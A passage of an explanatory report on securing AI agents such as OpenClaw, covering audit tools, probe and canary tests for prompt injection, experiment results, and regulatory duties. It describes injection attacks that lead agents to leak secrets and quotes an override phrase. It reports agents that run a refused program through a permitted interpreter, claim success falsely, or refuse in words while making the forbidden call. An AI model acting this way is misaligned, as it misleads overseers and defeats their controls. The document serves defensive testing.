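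| 12 | Log outside the agent's reach | From the agent's account, try to delete a stored entry | Refusal and unchanged entry | A change of log location or collector |
| 13 | Stop, revoke and rebuild | Stop the agent without using chat, revoke a token and restore a backup | Timed record of the drill | New staff, accounts or backup system |

Rows 1 to 3 come first because they block attacks a stranger could make today. OpenClaw also tells operators to address open chats that can reach tools first, then public network exposure. Rows 4 to 9 limit what a misled agent can do, and the rest deal with problems that build up or need repair. The operator should still rehearse the emergency stop before the agent handles real data. If an agent is already running and may have leaked a key, the operator should revoke that key before doing anything else.

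The operator should repeat the whole list after each update to the agent, because the Trail of Bits audit found flaws that could make a correct setting fail. Monthly updates make this a lot of manual work, so the operator should write scripts for the tests that need no judgement, such as the port scan and the forbidden file reads. Each result needs a date, the agent's version and a copy of the configuration so that people can tell later which installation passed.

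### What the published checklists cover

Li and colleagues divide an agent's work into eight stages where failures can build up: taking in messages, authenticating at the gateway, assembling context and memory, planning, running tools, loading extensions, delivering replies, and keeping logs. These stages provide a way to compare checklists.

The checklist for OpenClaw's audit command is the most specific of those published. As of December 2026, *Security audit checks* lists detailed checks for the gateway, tool settings, extensions and log file permissions. It lists no check for false memories or for an agent that interprets a vague request too broadly. The enterprise guidance that *ASTELD* summarises partly fills this gap by recommending that operators monitor outbound connections and changes to memory files.

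The software-security foundation OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It covers more of the eight stages, including memory poisoning, and adds failures that spread between agents. But it is a list of risks, so an operator still has to work out which setting in a particular agent deals with each one.

China has a national guideline dated 22 March 2026, in addition to the security-baseline guideline from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and Tencent Cloud mentioned earlier. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the national emergency response centre for computer networks and a cybersecurity association wrote the national guideline for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. It advises ordinary users to install OpenClaw on dedicated devices or virtual machines,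 according to *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (Xinhua, 2026). This is stricter than OpenClaw's own default.

Shorter lists are easier to follow but can go out of date or create new problems. UCAS's *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* gives university users a five-point list covering open ports, authentication, account rights, stored keys and sensitive data. It describes gateway authentication as off by default, but OpenClaw's July documentation describes it as required. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* lists a reverse proxy with authentication as one way to protect the gateway. Operators who use one must also configure the gateway to recognise the proxy, or it may treat outside traffic as local.

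NIST, the US standards institute, is developing control overlays for AI systems. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of cybersecurity controls adapted from a standard baseline for a particular use. That format would suit a regulated organisation that already follows NIST's general controls. But as of August 2026, the overlays for single agents and groups of agents were still proposed use cases. NIST had an annotated outline for predictive AI, but the outline does not cover tools such as a shell or a mailbox.

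### What a configuration scanner sees

A configuration scanner compares settings with a list of known mistakes. The command `openclaw security audit` checks OpenClaw's configuration and file permissions, gives each finding a severity, and usually names the setting to change. It can also detect risky combinations of settings. For example, it reports a critical problem if anyone can message an agent that has elevated tools.

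The `--deep` option also contacts the running gateway and scans the code of plugins and skills. It checks up to 500 source files for each plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. If it reaches the file limit, it adds a warning that some files went unchecked.

The `--fix` option makes only a limited set of changes. According to OpenClaw's July documentation, it restricts open group chats to lists of permitted groups or senders, turns the removal of secrets from logs back on, and tightens file permissions. The December catalogue marks only file-permission problems as automatically fixable. Neither source describes a fix that turns on the sandbox, removes the shell tool or moves the gateway to a safer address. The operator should save an audit report before and after running the fix to see what changed and what remains.

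A clean report means only that the scanner found none of the problems it checks for. Its catalogue includes a warning for sandbox settings configured while the sandbox is off, but none for having no sandbox. A single user with private chats could therefore get no sandbox warning while every command runs on the host. The scanner also cannot check whether a connected mailbox token grants too much access, because the mail provider holds that information.

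The scanner also can't check whether the rules match what the operator intended. Eykholt and colleagues note that OpenClaw's rules apply at several levels (the whole gateway, one agent, one session or one tool) with a complicated order of precedence. A valid rule can still permit something the operator meant to forbid, and an audit may not flag it. For instance, an operator who wants the agent to read only the "Invoices 2026" folder might give it access to the whole "Invoices" folder, a valid setting that lets it open ten years of records.

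Operators can also suppress findings they have accepted. The audit then notes that suppressions are active, but a reviewer who sees only a count of critical findings may miss this note. Some suppressions are reasonable, because a finding is not always a mistake. For example, the audit reports a critical finding when an operator lets a proxy authenticate users, which can be a deliberate choice. A reviewer should ask for the full report and a reason for each suppression.

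### Negative tests

In a negative test, the tester asks the agent to do something it should be unable to do. This shows whether a limit works, which a scanner can't show because it checks only that a setting is present.

A model's refusal can obscure whether a control works. Suppose the operator asks her invoice agent to open a payroll file, and the agent declines because the data is private. The file may still be unprotected, and the same model may open it if the request is worded differently. The control passes only if the operating system or harness blocks the read. The operator should therefore first run the forbidden command without the model, from the agent's account and inside its sandbox, and then ask the agent to run it.

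Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, checked the restrictions in their experiment with three kinds of automatic probe, which an operator can copy:

- A **direct probe** tries the forbidden action in the obvious way, such as opening a blocked website.
- An **adversarial probe** tries to get around the limit. Theirs started one shell inside another, connected to a bare IP address, used a different port, and checked whether a child process kept the restrictions.
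- An **enablement probe** checks that permitted actions still work.

If a required probe failed, they discarded that environment without starting the agent in it. An operator can apply the same rule with a script that runs the probes each time the machine starts and launches the agent only if every probe gives the expected result.

The enablement probes matter because an agent that cannot start will pass every other test. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini CLI did not start in any of the 40 trials in which the project folder was marked as untrusted. All the attacks therefore failed, but the agent also completed none of its tasks.

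Adversarial probes can find gaps that direct probes miss. In one of the same experiments, the coding agent Qwen Code had a list of permitted commands and correctly rejected a malicious checking program. After finishing the legitimate work, it ran the program anyway through Python, which was on the list. In another trial, it completed the task without running the program, so the task did not require it.

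An agent's own account of a test is poor evidence of what it did. Zhu and colleagues note that a model can refuse in words while making the forbidden tool call, or report success when nothing has changed. The operator should instead check the file, the account balance or the receiving server.

### Tests with injected instructions

To test for prompt injection, the operator hides an instruction in material the agent will read during an ordinary task. She also needs a canary, a unique, worthless string that stands in for a secret. If the canary turns up where it should not be, the data has leaked. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) used canaries to test OpenClaw, kept all powerful operations in an isolated sandbox, and recorded each tool call with its arguments and result.

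For the invoice agent, the operator could put a canary in a bank-details file and send the agent a supplier's email whose footer asks it to attach that file "for verification". She then asks the agent to process the day's invoices as usual, and checks both whether it entered them correctly and whether the canary reached the supplier.

The hidden instruction in a test should look like part of the agent's task. Zhu and colleagues tested a filter in the open-source agent gptme that searches tool results for typical injection phrases and adds warnings. It barely helped against attacks disguised as ordinary steps, such as a required upload before release, and attack success fell only from 26.7 to 23.3 per cent. A test that uses only "ignore your previous instructions" would make such a filter seem more effective than it is.

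The operator also has to check what left the system. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied a coding agent that had to send a status report to an approved server. The agent's sandbox had no network connection, so a program outside it checked the destination of the agent's requests and then sent them. An injected instruction told the agent to add a secret to the report. The destination was approved, so the outside program delivered the secret along with the report.

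Singh and Srinivasa then added a check for any complete line from the secrets file. Two attacks in their larger set got past it by sending the secret value without the name in front of it. In a separate set of 72 runs, the detector they used to score the results missed three leaks. An operator who searches the receiving server only for the exact canary could miss leaks in the same way, so she should also search for encoded, shortened and split versions.

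Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend measuring what happens during a run, such as broken rules and gaps in the record, as well as the final outcome. If the agent tries to send the canary and the firewall stops it, the data is safe, but the model followed the attacker's instruction and only one control prevented the leak. The operator should record that result separately from a run in which the agent ignored the instruction.

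### What a clean result is worth

A firewall that blocks an address will normally block it every time, so trying many different routes is more useful than repeating the same connection hundreds of times. But a model may respond differently to the same email on each run, so tests of its behaviour need repetition, and even a perfect score does not rule out a later failure.

Suppose the agent fails at a certain kind of task with probability *p*, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

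(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 100 failures in 10,000 similar tasks. The operator needs 3,000 clean trials to lower that upper bound to 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6 per cent.

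Published results need the same caution. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, no attack succeeded against Codex CLI with its network isolation on, across 40 checks. Those checks came from only 20 trials, so the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent by exact calculation (the approximation is slightly high for small *n*). The isolation itself gives more confidence in this case, because it blocks connections without depending on the model's judgement.

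The trials must also resemble the real work. Testing the agent on one email 300 times shows how it handles that email. Using 300 different emails is more informative, but if one person wrote them all from the same template, they may all leave out the same kinds of cases.

The assumption fails against an attacker. The bound describes the average failure rate on inputs like those in the test, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. He can send one version, see what happens, and change the wording until something works. Even if the failure rate stayed at 1 per cent, 100 independent attempts would give him a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Once he finds wording that works, he can reuse it, and his success rate may then be far above 1 per cent. OpenClaw's code is public, so he can also practise on his own copy.

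The operator should therefore use the 3/*n* bound for ordinary mistakes and known attacks. For attackers who adapt, it is safer to assume an injection will eventually succeed and to test what the agent can reach afterwards. A person who spends several days trying to break into the installation, changing approach after each failure, gives better evidence about such attackers than a fixed set of emails does. If they fail, that shows only that they did not manage it in the time available.

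### Experiments on default and hardened agents

Few experiments change an agent's security settings and keep everything else the same. The largest is Zhu and colleagues' study from October 2026, which used six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six ran on the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers wrote or adapted 23 programming tasks, hid attacks in the project files and services, and ran 2,500 trials with individual settings turned on or off.

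Programs checked the results automatically. In the table, attack success is the share of checks that found a harmful effect, and task success is the share that found a correct piece of work. The figures combine all the agents that the researchers could test in both positions of the setting.

| Setting | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task success, off | Task success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
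| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Untrusted-project mode | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |

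Automatic approval is the only setting here that removes a protection. When it was off, a second AI model reviewed the requests, so the first row does not show how well human reviewers would have done.

Each setting was tested on its own two to four tasks, with different attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the settings. For example, lists of forbidden commands appear to do much better than lists of permitted ones, but the attacks in that row were deleting a database table and copying a signing key, which a tester can name in advance. An operator facing unknown attacks can't list them all.

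Most of the lost work failed because a control blocked something the task needed. With network isolation, 161 of the 162 additional failed task checks involved network access that the task required. Allowing only the necessary sites might recover some of this work, but the attack could then use those sites too. Limits on file paths and commands caused almost no lost work because legitimate work could continue within them.

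The averages don't show how much results varied between agents. Limits on file paths reduced attack success from 100 per cent to zero in Codex CLI but left it at 97.5 per cent in Claude Code. Lists of permitted commands cut it to 23.3 per cent in Claude Code but only to 95 per cent in gptme. Settings with the same purpose can therefore have very different effects in two products, which is the best reason for operators to run negative tests on their own agents.

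Zhu and colleagues also surveyed the settings of 40 coding agents. Of the 205 security mechanisms they could confirm, 109 were off by default. Both counts include automatic approval, which is safer when off. Without it, 83 of 175 protective mechanisms (47 per cent) were off by default.

Singh and Srinivasa's main experiment was smaller, with 410 runs on one open-weight model, Gemma 4. They saw no harm from any attack when the sandbox was on. But ordinary tasks succeeded in only 6 of 8 runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second, and all the failures were uploads that the sandbox blocked. Allowing approved uploads fixed these failures but brought back the leaks described earlier.

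The experiments on OpenClaw itself say less about configuration:

- *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested 47 attack scenarios. Depending on the model, OpenClaw stopped between 17 and 83 per cent of them without extra protection, and up to 91.5 per cent with an added approval layer. No real people took part in the approvals, so the higher figure probably overstates what a tired reviewer would achieve. Every configuration stopped less than a third of the attempts to escape the sandbox.
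- *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) added a written rule telling the agent to ask before changing files that affect later sessions. In four comparisons, each averaged over five runs, successful injections fell from between 68 and 97 per cent to between 0 and 17 per cent. This is a large effect for a few sentences, though nothing outside the model enforces them.
- *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, and 113 succeeded (55.1 per cent). Without a hardened version for comparison, this result cannot show how much better settings would have helped.

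None of these experiments compares a default OpenClaw installation with the project's own hardened baseline. The evidence that settings matter comes mainly from coding agents, which are easier to confine than a personal assistant.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how hardening affects task success and cost, but they did not measure its benefit. They ran 12 combinations of model and coding agent on 89 tasks, three times each, with and without a strict policy. The policy removed administrator rights, made system files read-only and limited connections to 205 listed domains plus the agent's own provider. The success rate fell for every combination, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent. Part of the drop in success came from seven tasks that the policy made impossible.

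The agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, almost all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source code because its usual download was blocked. Trials that ran into the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. An operator who sets an alarm for every refusal will therefore get many false alarms, and should first record how often ordinary tasks cause refusals.

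The researchers could largely predict which tasks the policy would make harder by running each task's standard solution under it before looking at the agents' results. Where the standard solution still worked, the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent. Where it failed but another solution existed, success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. An operator can run a similar check by doing each routine task by hand from the agent's restricted account. If a step fails, she can supply the missing file or program in advance, or decide that the task is not worth the extra access.

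## What rules in finance, health care and government require

Some of the controls in the checklist are legal duties for regulated organisations. The laws behind them cover who may open a record, which messages a firm must keep and who is responsible for a supplier's work. Few of these laws mention AI agents, but they apply whatever software the organisation uses. A hospital cannot pass these duties to an open-source project whose program it downloaded for free.

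Most of what regulators have published about agents is guidance, which describes what they consider good practice. An organisation may depart from guidance, though an examiner may ask why. The binding duties come from older rules on access, records and suppliers, and a regulator can fine an organisation for breaking them.

### US brokerages

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. According to *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, those rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. The broadest is Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. For agents, FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor access to systems and data, where a person should oversee the work, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions, but it leaves those decisions to each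 firm.

FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Its suggested practices include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear shutdown authority, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). The last suggestion would exclude trade-execution agents, which Ruppert's January post on FINRA's website, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists among the types some firms were exploring.

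Neither document creates a new rule. Letting an agent trade doesn't by itself break a FINRA rule, but the firm must show that its supervision is adequate. If the firm has direct access to an exchange, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) market access rule also requires automatic checks that block orders above preset limits. The firm must keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so a trading limit written into the agent's instructions would not be enough.

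Record-keeping rules affect OpenClaw more than most software because it works through chat apps. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokerages to keep business communications for at least three years. Brokerages must store electronic records so that nobody can alter or erase them, or keep a full audit trail of any changes. OpenClaw's transcripts do not meet this standard by themselves, because the account that runs the agent can edit the database that stores them. So a brokerage has to copy the messages to a separate archive and turn off any chat channel that the archive cannot capture.

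Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms' use of GenAI*, notes that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on who receives it. The category can determine whether someone must approve the message before it is sent. Under FINRA Rule 2210, a written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a qualified supervisor must usually approve it before use. An agent may send a message to one client itself if the firm reviews its correspondence properly, but it should only be able to save a draft of a market update to 200 clients.

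FINRA also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. This goes further than keeping client messages, and it is unclear how much of an agent's internal workings the binding rules cover. A firm that also keeps the tool calls can show a regulator how the agent produced a message, but it then has to protect more confidential data.

### US banks after SR 11-7

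For 15 years, US banks managed the risks of their statistical models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators withdrew that letter and replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

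Agents remain subject to oversight despite the exclusion. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. The guidance still covers conventional models, so if an agent runs a bank's credit-scoring model, the scoring model is in scope even though the agent isn't. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices.

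The binding security standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act require each bank to have an information security programme, consider access controls on systems that hold customer information, and adopt those that are appropriate to its risks. The standards don't mention agents or sandboxes, but a bank would find it hard to defend an agent that can open every customer file because it inherited an employee's login.

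More specific guidance may follow. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that the three regulators would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

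US regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous AI systems and whether they use Chinese-developed technology, according to unnamed sources in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A bank that uses an open-source agent should therefore be able to name the model behind it as well as the harness.

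### The EU's rules for financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Its binding requirements translate into agent settings more directly than the US rules do. Firms must limit access to data and systems to what legitimate, approved work requires. The detailed standards under DORA name least privilege and require firms to protect logs from tampering and deletion.

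DORA also makes a financial firm fully responsible for meeting its duties when it uses an outside technology supplier, which normally includes a company that hosts the agent's model. The firm must record the contract in a register and include terms on matters such as where the supplier processes data and how the contract can end. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs audit rights and a tested plan for leaving the supplier. An open-source harness can make leaving easier because it often works with several providers' models, but the firm still has to retest the agent with the new model.

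A firm that downloads OpenClaw's code has no contract with the project, so nobody outside the firm has promised to fix flaws or help after an incident. DORA's detailed standards require firms to test open-source code before live use where feasible, so the firm must do or buy the assurance work that a vendor might otherwise supply.

The firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. OpenClaw deletes its dated log files after 24 hours by default, so a firm that relies on them could lose evidence while preparing its first report.

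### Patient data under HIPAA

The US health privacy law HIPAA applies to health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its Security Rule requires systems to allow access only to "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights, so an agent needs its own. The rule also requires a unique identity for each user, which an agent working through a receptionist's login would undermine.

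HIPAA's audit control rule requires a clinic to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient data, so collecting logs that nobody reads would not satisfy it. HIPAA also requires organisations to keep their security policies and certain other documents for six years, but it sets no retention period that covers every system log, so the clinic has to choose one and justify it.

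The minimum-necessary rule limits how much data an agent may use. An agent that reschedules appointments needs patients' names, phone numbers and appointment times, but not test results or doctors' notes. The clinic should give it a login that opens only the calendar, or a daily file with only those fields. The rule has exceptions, including for disclosures to a provider for treatment, but they don't cover routine scheduling by an office agent.

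OpenClaw's default file access makes these duties hard to meet. If the agent can still open the clinical notes, an instruction to ignore them is weak evidence that the clinic has reasonably limited the agent's access. HIPAA does not specify a sandbox or a container, so the clinic may choose how to enforce the limit.

A clinic must also sign a business associate agreement with any company that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient data on its behalf. The agreement limits how the company may use the data and requires it to protect the data, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. The company that hosts the agent's model normally falls under this rule, so the clinic needs a signed agreement with it before the agent handles any real patient records. The clinic needs the agreement even if the company promises not to train on the data or not to keep it.

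Besides the model provider, a chat service that stores messages, a transcription service and a hosted memory store can also receive patient data. The clinic should list every destination and block those without an agreement. A self-hosted OpenClaw installation sends no patient records to the OpenClaw project in normal use, so the clinic doesn't need a contract with the project. If the clinic uses a local model, it doesn't need an agreement for the model either.

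If an agent sends a clinic's patient records to the wrong place, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the data was compromised. Good logs can reduce the number of patients the clinic has to notify. Without them, the clinic may have to assume the agent exposed everything it could reach.

### When an agent is a medical device

In the United States, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a medical device. The law excludes software for administrative support, such as an agent that books appointments or processes bills. Because classification depends on intended use, the same agent may be ordinary office software in one clinic and part of a medical device in another.

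US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from its definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them, and it must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart traces. An agent that tells patients what dose to take does not qualify, because its users are not health professionals. An agent that changes the dose itself also does not qualify, because that goes beyond supporting a decision.

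The EU also looks at the intended purpose. It generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in risk class IIa or higher, where an outside body must assess it. Developers of general-purpose agents usually don't intend them for medical use, so a company that sells one for diagnosis may take on the manufacturer's duties. Removing the agent's write access to patient records reduces the harm it can do, but the agent may still be a medical device, since software can qualify as one just by making recommendations.

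### US government systems

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls. Federal law requires US agencies to apply it to most of their systems, and contracts often extend this requirement to suppliers. It is voluntary for other organisations.

Its least-privilege control covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which is a fair description of an agent. The control applies to systems that the agency rates as moderate or high impact. Another control, least functionality, applies at every level and requires agencies to configure systems with only the capabilities their mission needs. At moderate and high impact, agencies must also keep a list of authorised software and block everything else. An employee who installed OpenClaw without approval on an office computer at either of those levels would violate that requirement, even if the agent never ran.

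The configuration control requires the "most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements". OpenClaw's default of running host commands without an approval prompt is nearly the opposite. An agency could allow the same access only if the task needed it and someone had documented why.

The catalogue deliberately leaves many details for each agency to set, such as which functions to prohibit and how often to review privileges. NIST's proposed overlays for agents may eventually suggest values for these details.

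### What the allied agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agents, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is the most cautious official advice from these countries, though it is not law. It tells organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access" and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

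In one of its examples, an organisation gives an agent that manages purchasing broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and exploits the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted identity. Checking permissions at each request would make this attack harder, and using separate agents for purchasing and payment would limit what the attacker gains.

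Several recommendations translate directly into settings:

- The agent stops and refers the matter to a person when it is uncertain.
- It can use only approved tools in approved versions.
- It cannot change its own permissions or write to its logs.
- The operator, not the agent, decides which actions need approval.
- High-impact actions use credentials issued for that occasion.

A default OpenClaw installation fails most of this list, because the agent can run any shell command its account allows.

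The guidance has weaknesses as a working standard. It doesn't rank its many recommendations, and some are weaker than others. For example, it recommends filters for prompt injection, but the filter that Zhu and colleagues tested barely reduced attacks disguised as ordinary work. It is also not fully consistent, because it restricts agents to low-risk tasks and then describes controls for high-stakes ones. An organisation that followed the restriction strictly would not give an agent access to patient records or authority to make payments. One that goes further can still use the controls, but should record that it has departed from the main advice.

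### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that in March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal.

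The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a version of the same story, reports a stricter rule for some staff at state-run banks and agencies, who could not install OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network. Neither account describes a ban on private companies or the public.

The evidence comes from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). "Ban" is therefore too strong a word for the whole policy, though Tom's Hardware uses it in the headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The article itself describes a warning to state bodies, security guidelines published by the industry ministry's vulnerability database, and a separate warning from the central bank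 about AI in finance.

It is unclear whether the notices still apply. The national guideline of 22 March regulates the use of OpenClaw without forbidding it, but does not cancel an instruction to a state bank. Staff at a Chinese state body should assume they need written permission, even if the installation would meet the guideline.

### Who answers for a product built on a free agent

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that companies supply in the EU. From 11 December 2027, products that manufacturers sell must have a secure default configuration, no known exploitable flaws and a limited attack surface. Manufacturers can agree on different defaults with a business customer only for a tailor-made product. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty also covers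 products already on the market.

The Act does not cover free and open-source software outside commercial activity. It also places no duties on people who only contribute code to a project they don't control. A company that installs OpenClaw for its own use does not become a manufacturer, because it hasn't supplied a product to anyone.

A project that is free to download can still be commercial. Signs of this include selling the software or using it as a platform to earn money from other services. Outside funding alone does not make a project commercial. OpenAI's Codex CLI is free and open source, but it normally runs on models that OpenAI sells access to, so the Act probably covers it.

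The Act recognises a category between volunteers and manufacturers called "open-source software stewards", which are organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. The non-profit OpenClaw foundation is probably one, because companies build products on its code. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and, to the extent that it takes part in development, report actively exploited flaws. Authorities cannot fine a steward under the Act. A steward also doesn't have to ship secure defaults, so the Act does not directly require the foundation to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox.

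If a company sells an invoicing assistant built on OpenClaw under its own name, the company is the manufacturer. It must assess the open-source parts, choose secure defaults for the whole product and report any flaw it finds to the project that maintains the affected part. It cannot defend an unsafe default by saying that it is OpenClaw's default. Breaches of the main requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

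The support period may be the hardest duty to meet. A manufacturer must normally handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. OpenClaw guarantees only about a month of support for each extended-stable release, so the company would have to keep moving its customers to new releases or fix old ones itself.

The Act does not list the settings that make an agent secure by default. A manufacturer could argue that a personal assistant needs broad access to work, but would have difficulty arguing the same for an invoicing product that runs unrestricted shell commands, because invoicing doesn't require them.

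### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The AI Act adds duties when an agent is put to high-risk uses, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding who receives essential public benefits, and selecting job applicants. Entering supplier invoices is not a listed use. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

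Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The developer, or "provider", has heavier duties, including managing risk, preparing technical documentation and designing the system so that a person can stop it.

The Act's exemption for open-source AI ends when someone supplies the system or puts it into service for a high-risk use. A bank that uses a general-purpose agent to judge loan applicants may itself become the provider, because it changed the agent's intended purpose. Blocking the agent's access to credit decisions can therefore affect the bank's legal status.

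### From duty to setting

The settings below are one way to meet each duty, and several of them go further than the text strictly requires.

| Duty and who has it | Force | Permission setting | What the operator still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep business communications: US brokerages | Binding | Turn off unarchived chat channels; copy messages to a protected archive | How to capture messages; how much of the agent's internal working to keep |
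| Approve retail communications: US brokerages | Binding | Let the agent draft but not send | Who approves, among qualified supervisors |
| Supervise agents: US brokerages | Rule 3110 is binding; FINRA's advice on agents is not | Deny trading, payment and account-change tools | Whether to allow such access under supervision |
| Control access to customer data: US banks | Binding, but flexible | Separate account with access only to the files the task needs | Which controls suit the bank's risks |
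| Least privilege, protected logs and supplier control: EU financial firms | Binding | Narrow logins; logs on another machine; connections only to approved suppliers | The type of sandbox and the exact permissions |
| Access and audit controls: HIPAA organisations | Binding | Own identity for the agent; a record of each access | Log format, review schedule and how long to keep most logs |
| Minimum necessary data: HIPAA organisations | Binding, with exceptions | Mount only the needed files; limit the login to the needed fields | What the task reasonably needs |
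| Business associate agreement: HIPAA organisations | Binding | Block outside services that receive patient data without an agreement | Which provider to use, or whether to run a local model |
| Least privilege and least functionality: US federal agencies | Binding on most systems | Deny unneeded tools; permit only listed software | The values NIST leaves blank |
| Advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance: any organisation | Guidance | Approval for high-impact actions; no write access to logs or permissions | Whether to follow it |
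| Secure default configuration: manufacturers selling in the EU | Binding from 11 December 2027 | Ship with the sandbox on and host commands restricted | Which defaults are secure for the product; customers may later change them |
| Oversight and logs for high-risk uses: organisations using AI in the EU | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A working stop control; six months of logs | Which trained people oversee the agent, and when they step in |

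## How an operator decides whether to deploy

An organisation can meet all its legal duties and still have good reasons not to run an agent. Few rules forbid agents outright, so the operator usually must weigh the value of the task against the harm the agent could do. Six questions cover most of what the operator needs to know, and the agent is not ready for real data until all six have answers.

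### The questions and the possible outcomes

1. What is the worst plausible action, and could anyone undo it? The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to every file on company devices. An insider with no IT role asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The company can remove a bad patch, but it cannot recover logs that it kept nowhere else.
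2. What data and systems does the task need? The operator should start from the task and list every folder, account and outside address it uses. If she can't complete the list, a trial with invented data will show what is missing.
3. Which limits would hold if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted? Only limits outside the model count here, because "alignment is not a substitute for authorization", as *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) puts it.
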